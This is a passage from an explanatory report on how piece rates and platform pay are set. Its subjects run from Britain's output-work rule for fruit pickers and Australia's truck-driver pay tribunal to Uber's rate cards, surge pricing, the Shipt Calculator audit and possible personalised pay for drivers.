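hourly minimum wage ÷ (mean hourly output ÷ 1.2).

The 1.2 comes from a rule that treats each worker as having worked 120 percent of the time an average worker would have needed for the same output. The British government's guidance, *Minimum wage for different types of work*, explains that it keeps new workers from losing out while they are still slow. The guidance uses the example of a farm where the average picker gathers 24 kilograms of strawberries an hour. Dividing by 1.2 gives 20. The minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over has been £12.71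 since April 2026, according to the Low Pay Commission's *National Living Wage increases to £12.71 per hour* (2026), so the farm must pay

£12.71 ÷ 20 = 63.55p,

or 64p a kilogram after rounding up. Without the 1.2 it could pay 53p. The difference matters most to pickers who are slower than average.

| Kilograms picked in an hour | Hourly pay at 53p | Hourly pay at 64p |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | £8.48 | £10.24 |
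| 20 | £10.60 | £12.80 |
| 24 | £12.72 | £15.36 |

A picker can be about a sixth slower than average and still earn the minimum wage. Someone who picks 16 kilograms an hour earns less, but the farm has not broken the law. The rate rises with the minimum wage. Cominetti (2026), in *It's good to be flexible*, reports that the adult minimum will be £13.21 from April 2027, which will raise the farm's lowest rate to 67p.

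The worker must receive written notice in advance of the assumed speed and the pay for each piece, and is entitled to hourly pay if the notice is incomplete. Like the particulars clause of 1891, this lets workers check how their pay was calculated. But the employer runs the speed test alone, whereas in the cotton trade an expert from each side inspected the mill. The method also suits strawberry picking better than taxi driving, because each kilogram takes about as long to pick as the next, while taxi trips vary.

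### An impartial chairman for garment prices

British boards set minimum rates and left each workshop to decide anything above them. Clothing manufacturers and unions in the United States went further by private agreement, giving outsiders the power to settle the rate for making a single garment.

New York's cloakmakers ended a mass strike in 1910 with the Protocol of Peace, which the lawyer Louis Brandeis helped to negotiate. In each shop, a committee of workers settled piece prices with the employer. Complaints went to a grievance board with equal numbers from each side, and from there to a board of arbitration. The grievance board had no neutral member to break a tie, and the arbitrators met too rarely to clear the backlog. The manufacturers also faced competition from small contractors outside the agreement, and fought with the union over the right to dismiss workers. They withdrew in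 1915, and a lockout the next year ended the system.

Hart, Schaffner and Marx, a large maker of men's clothing in Chicago, reached its own agreement in 1911, after a strike that began the previous autumn. It soon added a trade board with an impartial chairman who could hear ordinary shop disputes as they arose. When a garment changed, representatives of the firm and the workers tried to agree on a new price, and if they could not, the trade board decided. They started from the old price and asked how much the work had changed, so the chairman did not have to work out a fair wage from first principles.

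This system lasted for decades and spread to other Chicago firms. It had one large employer that wanted uninterrupted production, a union able to hold its members to a ruling, and a neutral chairman who knew the shop. The New York protocol, by contrast, had to cover numerous small firms, many of which could close and reopen under another name.

### Minimum rates for owner-drivers

A worker who is legally an independent contractor usually falls outside minimum-wage and bargaining laws. Australian truck owner-drivers are in this position. They haul goods for larger companies but buy the truck and pay for fuel and repairs themselves, so a minimum rate for them has to cover the cost of the truck as well as their labour.

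New South Wales has had such rates since 1979. Rawling, Johnstone and Nossar (2017), in *Compromising Road Transport Supply Chain Regulation*, report that owner-drivers doing local work in many parts of the state's industry are entitled to minimum rates, now under chapter 6 of the Industrial Relations Act 1996. The state's Industrial Relations Commission sets the rates through orders such as the General Carriers Contract Determination. Rawling and colleagues say the system has had support from both main parties and has not seriously harmed transport businesses. They favour this kind of regulation, and Rawling gave evidence to the national tribunal, which they defend, but the system's long survival supports their view.

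A Labor government set up the national Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal in 2012, after a series of inquiries into fatal truck crashes. Big customers such as supermarkets set freight prices, and transport companies passed the pressure down to subcontractors and then to drivers, who often received nothing for time spent queuing and loading. Pyburne (2016), in *Bills Digest no. 109, 2015–16*, a briefing for the Australian Parliament, cites a 2008 National Transport Commission report that found enough evidence to link pay rates and methods to speeding, long hours and illicit drug use. The tribunal could set pay for employed and contract drivers, and could bind the supermarkets as well as the firms that hired the drivers. Some of its members came from the workplace tribunal and others had experience of the industry.

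The tribunal's first order dealt with written contracts, safe driving plans and prompt payment. Its second, the payments order, set minimum rates per hour and per kilometre for contract drivers who carried supermarket goods or drove long distances. The consultancy KPMG calculated the rates from a cost model, and the tribunal cut some of them considerably before it issued the order in December 2015. The order covered time spent waiting, loading and taking compulsory rest breaks. It also required companies above the hirer in the supply chain to audit what drivers received.

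### What went wrong with the payments order

The order applied only to contractors. A freight company could avoid it by moving loads to its own employees or to another firm's, and many owner-drivers reported losing work when companies did this. The Australian Small Business and Family Enterprise Ombudsman's *Inquiry into the effect of the Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal's Payments Order* (2016) includes the account of a Tasmanian driver who calculated that the new rates would bring in $300 more a day, but who received no work while they were in force and lost between $5,000 and $6,000 in fourteen days. According to Pyburne, the August 2015 draft would also have applied to employed drivers, but the tribunal narrowed it in the final version.

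The rates also fitted badly with how truckers priced their work. Long-distance drivers usually accept a lower rate for the return load, because the truck has to come back anyway. Suppose a driver charges $3,000 for the outward trip and $1,000 for the return, and a new minimum requires $2,500 each way. A customer whose return load is worth only $1,000 to move will not pay $2,500, so the driver comes home empty with $3,000 instead of $4,000. Drivers also understood the order to mean that someone who collected part loads of cattle from three saleyards had to charge each customer for a full truck, and in April 2016 officials were still working out how to treat such trips.

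Many drivers heard about the order too late to object. The tribunal had held conferences and hearings over nearly two years, but the Ombudsman found no sign that it had tried to reach drivers beyond a notice on its website. Three quarters of the 138 people who answered the Ombudsman's survey first learned of the order after the tribunal had issued it. The order took effect three and a half months after it was issued, and an online calculator for the rates appeared only in the last month before then.

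In March 2016 the tribunal received 39 applications to vary the order, most of which asked for a delay. It proposed postponing the start to January 2017, held hearings over the Easter weekend, and decided on 1 April not to delay the order. A federal judge suspended the order the same day. The full court lifted the suspension on 7 April, and the order took effect that afternoon. The government introduced a repeal bill on 18 April, and both houses passed it the same day. The order and the tribunal both ended on 21 April, two weeks after the order took effect.

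Accounts of the protests differ. The Ombudsman heard from drivers who had fallen behind on truck payments and lost sleep, and some people said that drivers had taken their own lives. But the inquiry did not check these accounts, which came mostly from people who chose to come forward, and the Ombudsman's job is to speak for small business. Rawling and colleagues argue that drivers were reacting to companies' threats to stop using contractors if the order took effect. They also note that an industry association promoted a petition claiming the new rates were at least 30 percent above the going rate, although the increase was much smaller for some routes. The conservative government had promised since 2013 to abolish the tribunal, and about 80 percent of the newspaper articles that Rawling and colleagues counted in the final weeks were critical.

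These accounts are compatible, since drivers lose the same income whether a company drops them out of necessity or to make a point. Rawling and colleagues also concede that setting contractors' rates without a matching mechanism for employee fleets was a structural weakness, which is close to the Ombudsman's main complaint, but they think the tribunal could have fixed it by amending the order. The union itself asked at the last moment to delay long-distance rates until 2017, so a compromise was at least possible. The two weeks of disrupted trade were too short to show whether companies would have returned work to owner-drivers once they had adjusted, or whether the roads would have become safer.

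The Ombudsman concluded that tribunals are suited to settling disputes and should not design complex rules for a whole industry. It also warned New South Wales against rates that bind only owner-drivers. Australia nevertheless went back to having a tribunal set minimum standards for contractors, this time including platform workers.

### The decline of wage boards and the case for them

Britain's trade boards became wages councils in 1945 and spread to shops, catering and other low-paid work. In 1986 Parliament removed workers under 21 from their scope and limited the councils to setting simpler rates. In 1993 it abolished the rest, except the agricultural boards. Ministers argued that the councils priced people out of jobs and were no longer needed. Other critics thought that the councils' orders were too complicated for small employers to follow and that there were too few inspectors to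 make dishonest employers comply.

Similar objections arose in Australia, where a 2014 government review of the road tribunal, quoted by Pyburne, argued that no regulator could easily find the right rates in a large and varied industry and that mistakes would distort the market. The review admitted that it could not measure the burden it predicted. A second review in 2016 concluded that the costs of the tribunal's orders far outweighed any safety benefit. The National Road Transport Association warned that the rates would prevent owner-drivers from giving customers an upfront quote. That objection has some force against any rule based on hours, since nobody knows in advance how long a journey will take. But a company could still quote a fixed price and add to the driver's pay afterwards if the trip ran over, as Uber promises to do after long delays in Britain.

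Defenders reply that complexity and weak enforcement are reasons to improve a board. The 1909 Act let a board vary rates by process and district, and a payments order could likewise have had a separate rate for return loads. Rawling and colleagues also cite the safety researcher Michael Quinlan, who recalled that employers had predicted ruin when minimum wages first arrived more than a century earlier, and judged the result largely a success. Britain partly reversed its decision in 1999, when a national minimum wage took effect. Every trade then had a floor that was easier to understand, but individual trades no longer had councils where workers' representatives could argue for more than the minimum.

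In *Can Wage Boards Work in America?*, Rosado Marzán argues that a wage board works in workers' favour only if they have some source of power outside the government. The paper describes how the US Congress removed the country's main industry wage boards in 1949, when Southern Democrats sided with Republicans. New York revived the idea for fast-food workers in the 2010s, but the board's members could not put their own decisions into effect, and the workers and employers concerned did not really bargain. Rosado Marzán had more hope for newer boards for domestic workers in Seattle and fast-food workers in California, because they had stronger powers and seats for the workers' own representatives. Both places also had active unions.

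## Rate cards, surge pricing and bonuses, 2010 to 2021

Ride-hail drivers in the 2010s had no wage board or union agreement, but they could work out their pay in advance from Uber's rate card, much as spinners had from the cotton lists. Uber has since dropped the rate card in London and many American cities, though drivers still compare today's offers with the old rates.

### The tariff and the commission

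Under the London rate card that Phillips announced in 2018, the driver received £12.28 for the example trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes, after a 25% commission. At the original 20%, the driver would have received £13.10.

American cards worked in the same way. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2018), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, give Uber's 2017 rates for Chicago, which make the example trip worth

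$1.70 + (30 × $0.20) + (7.5 × $0.95) = $14.83.

Uber raised its American commission from 20% to 25% in September 2015, but only for new drivers. A driver who joined after the change kept $11.12 of the $14.83, and one who joined earlier kept $11.86. Two drivers could therefore earn different amounts for the same trip, but the rule was simple and either could check it.

Uber changed its rate cards by announcement. *Uber to raise London fares early next year* (Mason, 2018) reported an extra 15p a mile to help drivers buy electric cars, which would bring the London passenger's fare for the example trip to £17.50. In November 2021 the city's minimum fare rose from £5 to £5.50, according to *Uber hikes fares in London by up to 25%* (Flanders, 2021). American drivers also faced cuts. *The Tools of Management* (Khovanskaya, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) records driver protests over lower fares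 in 2016 and 2018. In May 2019 drivers in several countries went on strike again, this time also demanding to see the companies' data.

In the United States, the fixed commission disappeared well before the rate card did. From the summer of 2016, Uber quoted passengers a separately calculated price but still paid drivers by time and distance. If a Chicago passenger agreed to pay $20 for the example trip, a driver on the 25% commission still received $11.12, or 56% of the fare. Morris (2017), in *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers*, reported that Uber admitted this could happen in an email to drivers after months of suspicion. By then the system covered 14 major markets.

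Uber briefly went back to a fixed commission in California in early 2020. The Rideshare Guy's *No More Upfront Pricing & Flat Rate Surge for Drivers in California!*, a post on a blog for drivers, works through a fare of $12.80. Uber first took a flat fee of $2.80, then 25% of the remaining $10, which left the driver $7.50 and gave Uber 41% of the fare. The flat fee raised Uber's share above 25%, but by less on more expensive trips. Under the same rules, Uber would have taken about 35% of a $22 fare.

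### How surge pricing worked

The card set the normal price. When passengers in an area requested more rides than the available drivers could handle, Uber's software raised the price there. Originally, it multiplied the fare, so at a surge of 1.6 the passenger paid 1.6 times the usual amount and the driver's pay rose in proportion. Passengers saw the higher price before they booked, and some decided to wait or travel another way. Drivers without a passenger saw a map of the surge areas and could head for one. The rates changed every two minutes, so a surge could end before a driver got there. A driver who had already started a trip kept the surge rate until it ended.

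Some drivers planned their week around surges. MPR News' *Uber plans to kill surge pricing* (2016) describes an Indiana driver who was logged in for an average of 42.4 hours a week. He kept track of local sports fixtures and conventions, and asked university fraternities and sororities about their plans.

Many economists thought the system worked well. Garg and Nazerzadeh (2019), in *Driver Surge Pricing*, summarise the argument that surge gives rides to the passengers who value them most and encourages drivers to work when and where passengers need them. Without it, a rush leaves only a few free cars, most of them far from the next passenger, and drivers waste time on long pick-ups. "Value" means willingness to pay, which also depends on how much money a passenger has. Uber and researchers who worked with it also emphasised that drivers could choose their own hours.

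### Why a multiplier made drivers refuse short trips

Around 2019 Uber began to replace the multiplier with a flat sum added to normal pay, such as $7.80 for any trip from the area. Garg and Nazerzadeh set out the theory behind this change in a paper. Nazerzadeh worked at Uber, and the company's pricing team helped with the paper.

Suppose a Chicago driver gets a request for a trip of 10 minutes and 2.5 miles during a surge that is about to end. At normal rates the trip pays $6.08. If the driver accepts, the surge ends before the drop-off, and after a 5-minute wait the driver gets a 20-minute trip that pays $10.45 at normal rates. If the driver refuses, a request for the 30-minute example trip arrives 5 minutes later, while the surge is still on. Both options take 35 minutes, including the wait. The table gives the total pay before Uber's commission.

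| Driver's choice | Surge of 1.6 times | Surge of $7.80 a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the short trip, then a normal one | $20.17 | $24.33 |
| Refuse it and wait for the long surge trip | $23.72 | $22.63 |

With a multiplier, the surge adds $3.65 to the short trip and $8.90 to the long one, so a driver with time for only one surge trip wants a long one, whereas a flat sum adds the same to both. The example leaves out the drive to the passenger and assumes the driver knows a longer trip is coming, but many drivers could not see the destination before the pick-up. Some phoned the passenger to ask and then cancelled, which was against Uber's rules.

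Garg and Nazerzadeh's model follows one driver through a market that switches at random between normal and surge conditions. They call a pay formula incentive compatible if the driver earns most in the long run by accepting every request. If conditions never change, paying in proportion to the length of the trip passes this test. Once surges come and go, a multiplier fails it in two ways. Drivers gain by refusing short trips during a surge, and they gain by refusing long trips at normal times, because they might miss the next surge. The formula that can pass is

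pay = m × τ + z × q(τ),

where τ is the length of the trip and q(τ) is the probability that conditions will be different when it ends. The platform sets m and z separately for normal and surge times. If surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them last an hour, q for a trip that starts in a surge is 45% after 10 minutes, 73% after 30 and 79% after 60. Since q soon levels off, the second part of the formula is close to a fixed sum for all but the shortest trips, which is why a flat bonus comes close to the ideal. The model also has a limit that no formula can overcome. If surges pay far more than normal times, drivers do better to wait for one than to accept every normal trip.

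They tested the idea on 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers for RideAustin, a nonprofit service in Austin, Texas, in early 2017. For each trip, they found another driver who was probably free nearby and compared what the two earned over the next 90 minutes. Under RideAustin's multiplier, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short surge trip. The researchers then recalculated the pay using flat sums that cost the same overall, and at high surge levels short trips became worth about $15 an hour more. RideAustin never paid flat sums, so this was a simulation, and it assumed drivers would have behaved the same way.

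A flat surge could pay drivers less than a multiplier on long trips. A 15-mile, hour-long trip from Chicago would pay $44.72 with a surge multiplier of 1.6 but $35.75 with a flat surge of $7.80, although Uber made some adjustment for very long trips. Uber restored the multiplier in California after AB5, a state law that threatened to make drivers employees. The Rideshare Guy, which called the flat version "penny surge", welcomed the multiplier's return in 2020. For a time, Uber also let drivers there choose their own multiplier. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Rolling Back Driver Features in California* reports that the company withdrew this popular option because it had made the supply of drivers "unreliable". Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* then listed surge as a dollar amount again.

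### Quests and streaks

Every driver in a city had the same rate card, but bonuses varied between drivers. Uber's Quest bonuses paid drivers extra for completing a set number of trips in a given period. One offer that The Rideshare Guy reproduces paid $40 for 70 trips or $85 for 90. A driver who stopped at 69 got nothing extra, and the 20 trips from 71 to 90 brought in another $45, or $2.25 each. Other bonuses rewarded several trips in a row, or guaranteed a minimum surge in a certain area at rush hour.

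According to Cook and colleagues, Uber based each driver's trip target on how often that driver had worked in previous weeks. This was an early form of personalised pay, since two drivers who completed the same 80 trips could receive different totals. The purpose was reasonable, because a target of 90 trips for everyone would have excluded most part-time drivers. But a driver who worked long hours one month could get a higher target the next, which penalised hard work much as factory rate cuts had. These bonuses made up less than 9% of the average driver's hourly earnings. Personalisation of the main payment, with software that might identify the lowest sum each driver would accept, became a serious concern only after the rate card was dropped.

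### A pay gap under a formula blind to sex

Men who drove for Uber in the United States earned more per hour than women, even though both had the same rate card. Cook and colleagues, one of whom worked at Uber, studied records of 1.87 million American drivers from January 2015 to March 2017. Before commission and expenses, men earned $21.28 per logged-in hour and women $20.04. Men earned about 7% more after the researchers allowed for differences between cities and weeks.

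To find the cause, the researchers examined hourly data on 120,223 Chicago drivers. The pay gap between men and women there was 3.6%, and it disappeared once they accounted for driving speed, experience, and where and when people drove. Speed explained nearly half of the gap, since men drove about 2% faster than women. Experience explained more than a third. Drivers with over 2,500 trips earned 14% more per hour than those in their first 100, and men gained experience faster because they worked longer weeks and were less likely to quit. Location explained most of the rest, as drivers tended to work near home and men more often lived near the busy, better-paid areas.

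A formula that pays mostly by the mile rewards speed. If the Chicago example trip takes 25 minutes instead of 30, the driver earns a dollar less for it but is free five minutes sooner. With 8 minutes between trips, about the Chicago average, hourly earnings rise from $23.41 to $25.14.

Passengers could cancel after seeing a driver's name and photo, but the study found no sign that this contributed to the gender pay gap. Bonuses slightly favoured men, who received an average of 90 cents per trip in early 2017, compared with 82 cents for women.

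Cook and colleagues described speed, experience and location as matters of preference, by which they meant whatever people choose within their constraints. The abstract of their later journal article refers to "preferences and constraints". A woman who chooses to avoid late trips from bars because she feels unsafe is hardly making a free choice. So the study shows that a gender pay gap can arise without anyone using a driver's sex to set pay, but it leaves open whether the result is fair.

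The study also measured earnings before Uber's commission. Women were more likely than men to have joined recently, so more of them paid the newer 25% commission instead of the older 20%. A driver on the older rate kept almost 7% more for the same trip, so the gender gap in take-home pay was probably wider than the gap before commission.

*Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect of location in Chicago's public trip records for 2018 to 2023. Passengers paid more per hour of driving in central and airport areas than in outlying ones. The city removes drivers' identities from the data, so these figures cannot show what individual drivers earned.

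### Delivery pay and the Shipt Calculator

Delivery apps usually combined base pay for each order with promotions and the customer's tip. Uber Eats, for example, paid separate rates for pick-ups, drop-offs and miles. Shipt, Target's grocery service, paid $5 plus 7.5% of the order's value, so a $50 order paid $8.75 before the tip.

Tips could hide a cut in what the company itself paid. If an app guarantees $10 for an order and counts a $4 tip towards it, the company pays only $6 and the worker earns no more than without the tip. Khovanskaya and colleagues report that workers for Instacart, another grocery service, exposed this practice by sharing breakdowns of their pay on social media. In Seattle, a group called Working Washington also organised Postmates couriers to refuse any job without a bonus.

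In early 2020 Shipt began switching workers to an undisclosed pay formula, which it said would reflect the effort an order took. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes how workers investigated it. Shipt's app showed past orders but could not export them, so organisers collected screenshots and copied the figures into a spreadsheet by hand. Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, worked with them to build the Shipt Calculator, a text-message service that read the screenshots and told workers how their pay compared with what the old formula would have paid.

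Because the old formula was public, the researchers could recalculate every order. In one case a worker received $14.00 for an order of $187.55, which would previously have paid

$5 + (0.075 × $187.55) = $19.07.

The researchers treated any order that did not match the old formula as evidence of the new one. The final data covered 5,271 orders from 140 workers, of which 3,119 were under the new formula. The new formula paid the average worker $0.57 more per order, but about 41% of workers earned less than before, and half of those lost at least 10%. The same people lost out week after week, which random errors in the estimates of effort could not easily explain. The researchers could not tell whether these workers did worse because they received different kinds of orders, because the formula used data about them as individuals, or for some other reason.

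The 41% figure is not a reliable estimate for Shipt's workforce of about 200,000, because organisers recruited the participants through a campaign and people who suspected a pay cut had more reason to join. The comparison of each order with the old formula is much more reliable, apart from occasional mistakes in reading the screenshots. The researchers also estimated that 35% of shifts paid below the state minimum wage before tips, but they had to guess the hours from the times of the first and last deliveries.

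Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020) quotes Shipt's reply that average base pay was consistent overall and slightly higher in some markets. The workers' own figures agreed with this, but a steady average is little help to workers whose pay has dropped. Shipt workers protested in October 2020 and demanded the return of a transparent pay scale.

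Later audits of Uber also pooled workers' records. The Shipt project had the temporary advantage of being able to compare each payment with a published rate for the same order. Workers who joined after the switch had never had such a rate, and if Shipt cut pay again, even longer-serving workers could compare the new pay only with past averages.

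## The move to trip-by-trip algorithmic pay from 2022

Shipt's workers could measure a pay cut because they still knew the old rate, and Uber's American drivers were soon in the same position. Uber first tried upfront pricing on some of them in 2021. By early 2022, according to The Markup, the system covered 24 cities in Texas, Florida, the Midwest and elsewhere. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026), a newer draft of the study of Uber's American switch, dates the system's spread across markets to between March and September 2022, though some states kept the rate card.

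The delivery companies DoorDash, Instacart and Shipt had adopted undisclosed pay formulas a few years earlier, and Uber built upfront pricing for food couriers before offering it to drivers. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, explained why to investors in February 2024, saying that drivers had asked above all to know the destination in advance, as couriers already did (Insider Monkey, *Uber Technologies, Inc. (NYSE:UBER) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*).

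### What an American driver sees now

An offer usually shows the total pay, the pick-up and drop-off points, and the time and distance to each. The driver can accept it, decline it or let it expire. Uber normally pays the amount offered even if the driver finds a shorter route. It pays more if unexpected traffic makes the trip much longer, and adds tips and waiting fees afterwards. The receipt shows the fare the driver accepted and the reason for any difference in the final pay.

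A driver can therefore check that Uber paid what it offered, but not how it calculated the offer. Drivers in these markets cannot go back to the old system.

Harry Hartfield, a spokesperson for Uber, told The Markup that the change would involve a "balancing" of payments, with less for long trips and more for short ones. Sam Vance, the Columbus driver, hurriedly accepted a trip to Cleveland and earned $90 for a five-hour round trip. Under the old rates, he would usually have earned at least $140. Hartfield said that Uber had seen no effect on earnings in cities where the system had run for more than six months. Both accounts can be true, since a driver who prefers long trips can lose money while average earnings stay level.

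### How British drivers lost sight of the fare

In Britain the tariff and the passenger's fare disappeared at different times. Uber began showing drivers there an upfront price in October 2020, but still based it on familiar factors such as distance, duration and surge.

In December 2021 the High Court ruled that ride-hail operators in London must contract directly with passengers instead of acting as agents for their drivers. Uber changed its terms across the UK the following March. Passengers now paid Uber, which paid drivers separately, so Uber removed the passenger's fare and its own commission from drivers' receipts. In Uber's illustration, a rate card of £2.40 plus £1.20 a mile and 12p a minute became one of £1.80 plus 90p a mile and 9p a minute, which were the same rates after Uber's 25% commission. The example trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes paid the driver £11.25 under either card,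 but the driver could no longer tell from the receipt whether the passenger had paid £15, as before, or £20.

Uber blamed the ruling for this. But since December 2024 it has given drivers a weekly statement that includes the total their passengers paid, which suggests that the new contracts never prevented disclosure.

Uber dropped the tariff next. In early 2023 it added the distance to the pick-up and the likely demand at the destination to its London formula. Uber said the same change outside London had already produced 500,000 more trips, because fewer requests went without a driver. WageIndicator's *The ADCU demand ban of Uber’s introduction of 'predatory' pay* (2023) records that the App Drivers and Couriers Union asked the Mayor of London to ban the system, which the union said used personal profiling to set pay.

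The guide to the new system still includes some rules that a driver can enforce. Apart from the rule on long delays, Uber recalculates the payment when a detour adds at least 20% and half a mile to the distance, and at least 15% and two minutes to the time. If the example trip takes 36 minutes, the driver has no claim for the delay alone, but has one if a closed road also lengthened the route from 7.5 miles to 9.5. Recalculation can also reduce pay. If the passenger gets out after two miles and eight minutes, Uber pays for the shorter trip because both figures are below 30% of the estimate.

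The weekly statement gives a driver less information. Suppose a driver makes only two trips in a week, each passenger pays £20, and the driver gets £10 for one trip and £18 for the other. The statement shows that Uber kept 30% of the week's fares, but the driver cannot tell that it kept half of one of them. Binns and colleagues note that Uber also forbids drivers from asking passengers what they paid.

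In late 2025 Uber wrote the variation into its contracts outside London. TaxiPoint's *Uber reveals that service fees can reach up to 49%* (2025) reports that the new terms let Uber take a fee of between 3% and 49% of the fare, including VAT, and vary it from trip to trip at its discretion. On a £20 fare the driver could receive anything from £10.20 to £19.40 without Uber breaching the contract. TaxiPoint reported that the App Drivers and Couriers Union asked its members to log off for five hours on 12 January 2026 in protest. It also quoted Kola, an Uber driver, from a report on Newcastle. He said drivers used to know they would get 75% of the fare, and that "we have been blinded from both sides".

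### Why the fare and the pay vary separately

In the United States, passenger fares and drivers' pay had been calculated separately since 2016. When this separation returned to California, Uber told drivers that its fee was now what the passenger paid minus what the driver earned. Upfront pricing also replaced the existing way of calculating drivers' pay.

Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) explains why passenger prices and driver pay still do not move together. Uber fixes the price before the passenger requests the ride, when it does not yet know which driver will accept. The driver's pay depends partly on how far away that driver is. If a passenger agrees to pay $30, Uber might pay $16 to a driver around the corner or $20 to one ten minutes away, and would keep $14 or $10 before insurance and other costs. Uber was replying to a test by Consumer Reports (2026), which estimated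 that Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber objected that the testers had put drivers and passengers in the same room, so there was almost no drive to the pick-up to pay for. It said its own average share was about 20% after insurance.

According to TaxiPoint, Uber says that varying its share of fares increases the number of trips available to drivers. Suppose a passenger will pay no more than £8 for a short trip in a quiet suburb, and no driver will do it for less than £7.50. Under a fixed 25% commission, the driver would get £6 and the trip would not happen. If Uber keeps only 50p, the driver gets £7.50 and the trip goes ahead. Uber can make up the difference by keeping more of other fares, but drivers don't know which trips subsidise others.

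### What Uber says it uses

The table lists the inputs Uber says it uses to set prices, combining its fullest list for drivers with its guides for Britain and the United States. It also shows what Uber says it leaves out. The statement about drivers' fares dates from 2023 and the one about passengers' prices from 2026.

| | Inputs |
|---|---|
| The trip | Estimated distance and duration, pick-up and drop-off points, distance to the pick-up |
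| Conditions at that moment | Surge, traffic, how busy the area and the destination are, how soon another trip is likely |
| Past trips in general | Demand and earnings by area, expected demand by time of day |
| Not used for drivers' fares | Race, ethnicity, acceptance rate, total earnings, previous trips |
| Not used for passengers' prices | Gender, race, ethnicity, disability, phone model, operating system, battery level |

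Binns and colleagues add the probability that the driver or the passenger will cancel.

Including the destination makes sense because it affects how long the driver waits for the next passenger. Suppose one 30-minute trip ends at a busy station, where the wait is 5 minutes, and another ends in a village, where it is 25 minutes. A rate card pays the same for both. A formula that aimed at $24 an hour, including the wait, would pay $14 for the station trip and $22 for the village trip. Uber says it wants every offer to be as good as the ones the driver misses, which is close to what Garg and Nazerzadeh called incentive compatibility. A driver who compared the two payments by the mile would see only that one was much worse. But Uber's formula also lowers pay for reasons unrelated to the driver's time. In its British guide, Uber says a short trip may pay less when many drivers are nearby.

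### Does Uber personalise drivers' pay?

NHPR's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023) describes a test by two brothers who opened the Uber app in the same room. Their offers were nearly identical, but one brother's paid slightly more. The company replied, "Uber does not personalize fares to individual drivers". It said its calculation ignored the personal factors in the table, and mentioned only a $1 bonus per ride for electric cars. Lyft, which faced the same criticism, said Dubal's research was biased and relied on selective data.

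Uber's later explanation of differences between passengers' prices might also explain the brothers' result. Prices update within seconds, and two phones side by side can register slightly different locations. Over many offers, these timing and location errors should favour each brother about equally, so they could not easily explain a lasting gap.

Ten months after Uber's denial, Khosrowshahi told investors that the company could do better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences" or behaviour. He said Uber had moved from flat rates to "point estimates for every single trip based on the driver". The first remark is about which drivers are offered which trips. The second could mean that pay is personalised, or that the price depends on where the driver is. Khosrowshahi was answering a question on a call, so his exact wording is weak evidence.

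Uber could keep its promise about fares and still pay similar drivers differently through the way it matches them with trips. Suppose its software values two trips at $10 and $14 by a formula that ignores who the driver is. If it then sends the $10 trip to a driver who usually accepts such offers, and the $14 trip to one who usually refuses them, each driver's pay depends on past behaviour. Uber says in its *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that its matching considers location, vehicle type and the likely wait for the next trip. It also describes a safety system that may prefer experienced drivers with good feedback for some late-night passengers. Drivers' individual records therefore already affect who gets which trip, though Uber gives safety as the purpose.

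In the same document, Uber promises not to use personal data to personalise prices, but a footnote limits the promise to consumers, and the pages on drivers' pay contain no equivalent. Uber doesn't admit to personalising pay, and says both there and in its *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025* (2025), which covers Europe, that it adjusts fares using aggregated, anonymised trip patterns. In July 2025 it again denied personalising pay, in response to a survey of drivers that San Francisco Public Press reported. These statements leave open whether a driver's record affects which offers they receive, and drivers cannot check the claims Uber does make.

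### How a platform could learn the lowest pay a driver will accept

A hypothetical example shows the potential gain. Suppose a platform has 100 drivers and one trip for each, and each trip is worth $20 to the platform after all costs except the driver's pay. Fifty of the drivers would accept $10, and the other 50 need $14.

If the platform must offer every driver the same amount, it will choose $14, because it then earns $6 on each of 100 trips, or $600. At $10 it would earn $10 on only 50 trips, or $500. The drivers who would have accepted $10 get $4 more than they needed. If the platform knows every driver's reservation wage, it can offer $10 to half of them and $14 to the rest. All 100 trips still take place, and the only change is that $200 moves from drivers to the platform.

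If 70 drivers would accept $10 instead, the best single price for the platform is $10, which earns it $700, and the 30 drivers who need $14 get no work. With personalised pay, the platform can offer those 30 drivers $14 and keep paying the others $10.

| Drivers who would accept $10 | Pay system | Trips | Platform earns | Drivers get above their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | $14 for all | 100 | $600 | $200 |
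| 50 of 100 | Personalised | 100 | $800 | $0 |
| 70 of 100 | $10 for all | 70 | $700 | $0 |
| 70 of 100 | Personalised | 100 | $880 | $0 |

Personalisation takes money from drivers without creating any work when there are fewer than 60 drivers, but above that number it brings in drivers whom a single price had shut out, and 30 more passengers get a ride. The new drivers receive only the least they would accept, so the platform keeps the measurable gain unless competition forces it to share.

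Drivers do not announce their reservation wages, but a platform could estimate a driver's from hundreds of answers to its offers. A driver who accepts $11 needs no more than $11 at that moment, and one who refuses $13 needs more. The platform could speed up the estimate by varying its offers at random. It could also pay close to the minimum without keeping records on individual drivers, by starting each trip at a low price and raising the offer until somebody accepts. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, quoted by San Francisco Public Press, wrote that "Uber now only has to pay the minimum any driver will accept", which could be true of either method.

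### Why drivers might hold out

A driver who understands this has a reason to refuse a good offer. Go back to the platform where 50 drivers would accept $10, and suppose that each expects one trip today and one tomorrow, and gives tomorrow's money 0.9 of the weight of today's. A driver who accepts a low offer today reveals that $10 is enough, and gets $10 tomorrow. A driver who refuses passes for someone who needs $14, and gets $14 tomorrow. The extra $4 is worth 0.9 × $4 = $3.60 today, so the driver should refuse anything below

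$10 + $3.60 = $13.60.

Learning which drivers will accept less is then expensive for the platform. If it offers $13.60 today, the 50 drivers who will work for less accept, the others refuse, and it earns $320. Tomorrow it can personalise pay and earn $800, but the total of $1,120 is less than the $1,200 it would earn by paying everyone $14 on both days. If the drivers suspect nothing, it can offer $10 today, earn $500 and still earn $800 tomorrow, a total of $1,300. In this example, personalised pay is more profitable than uniform pay only while drivers don't know about it.

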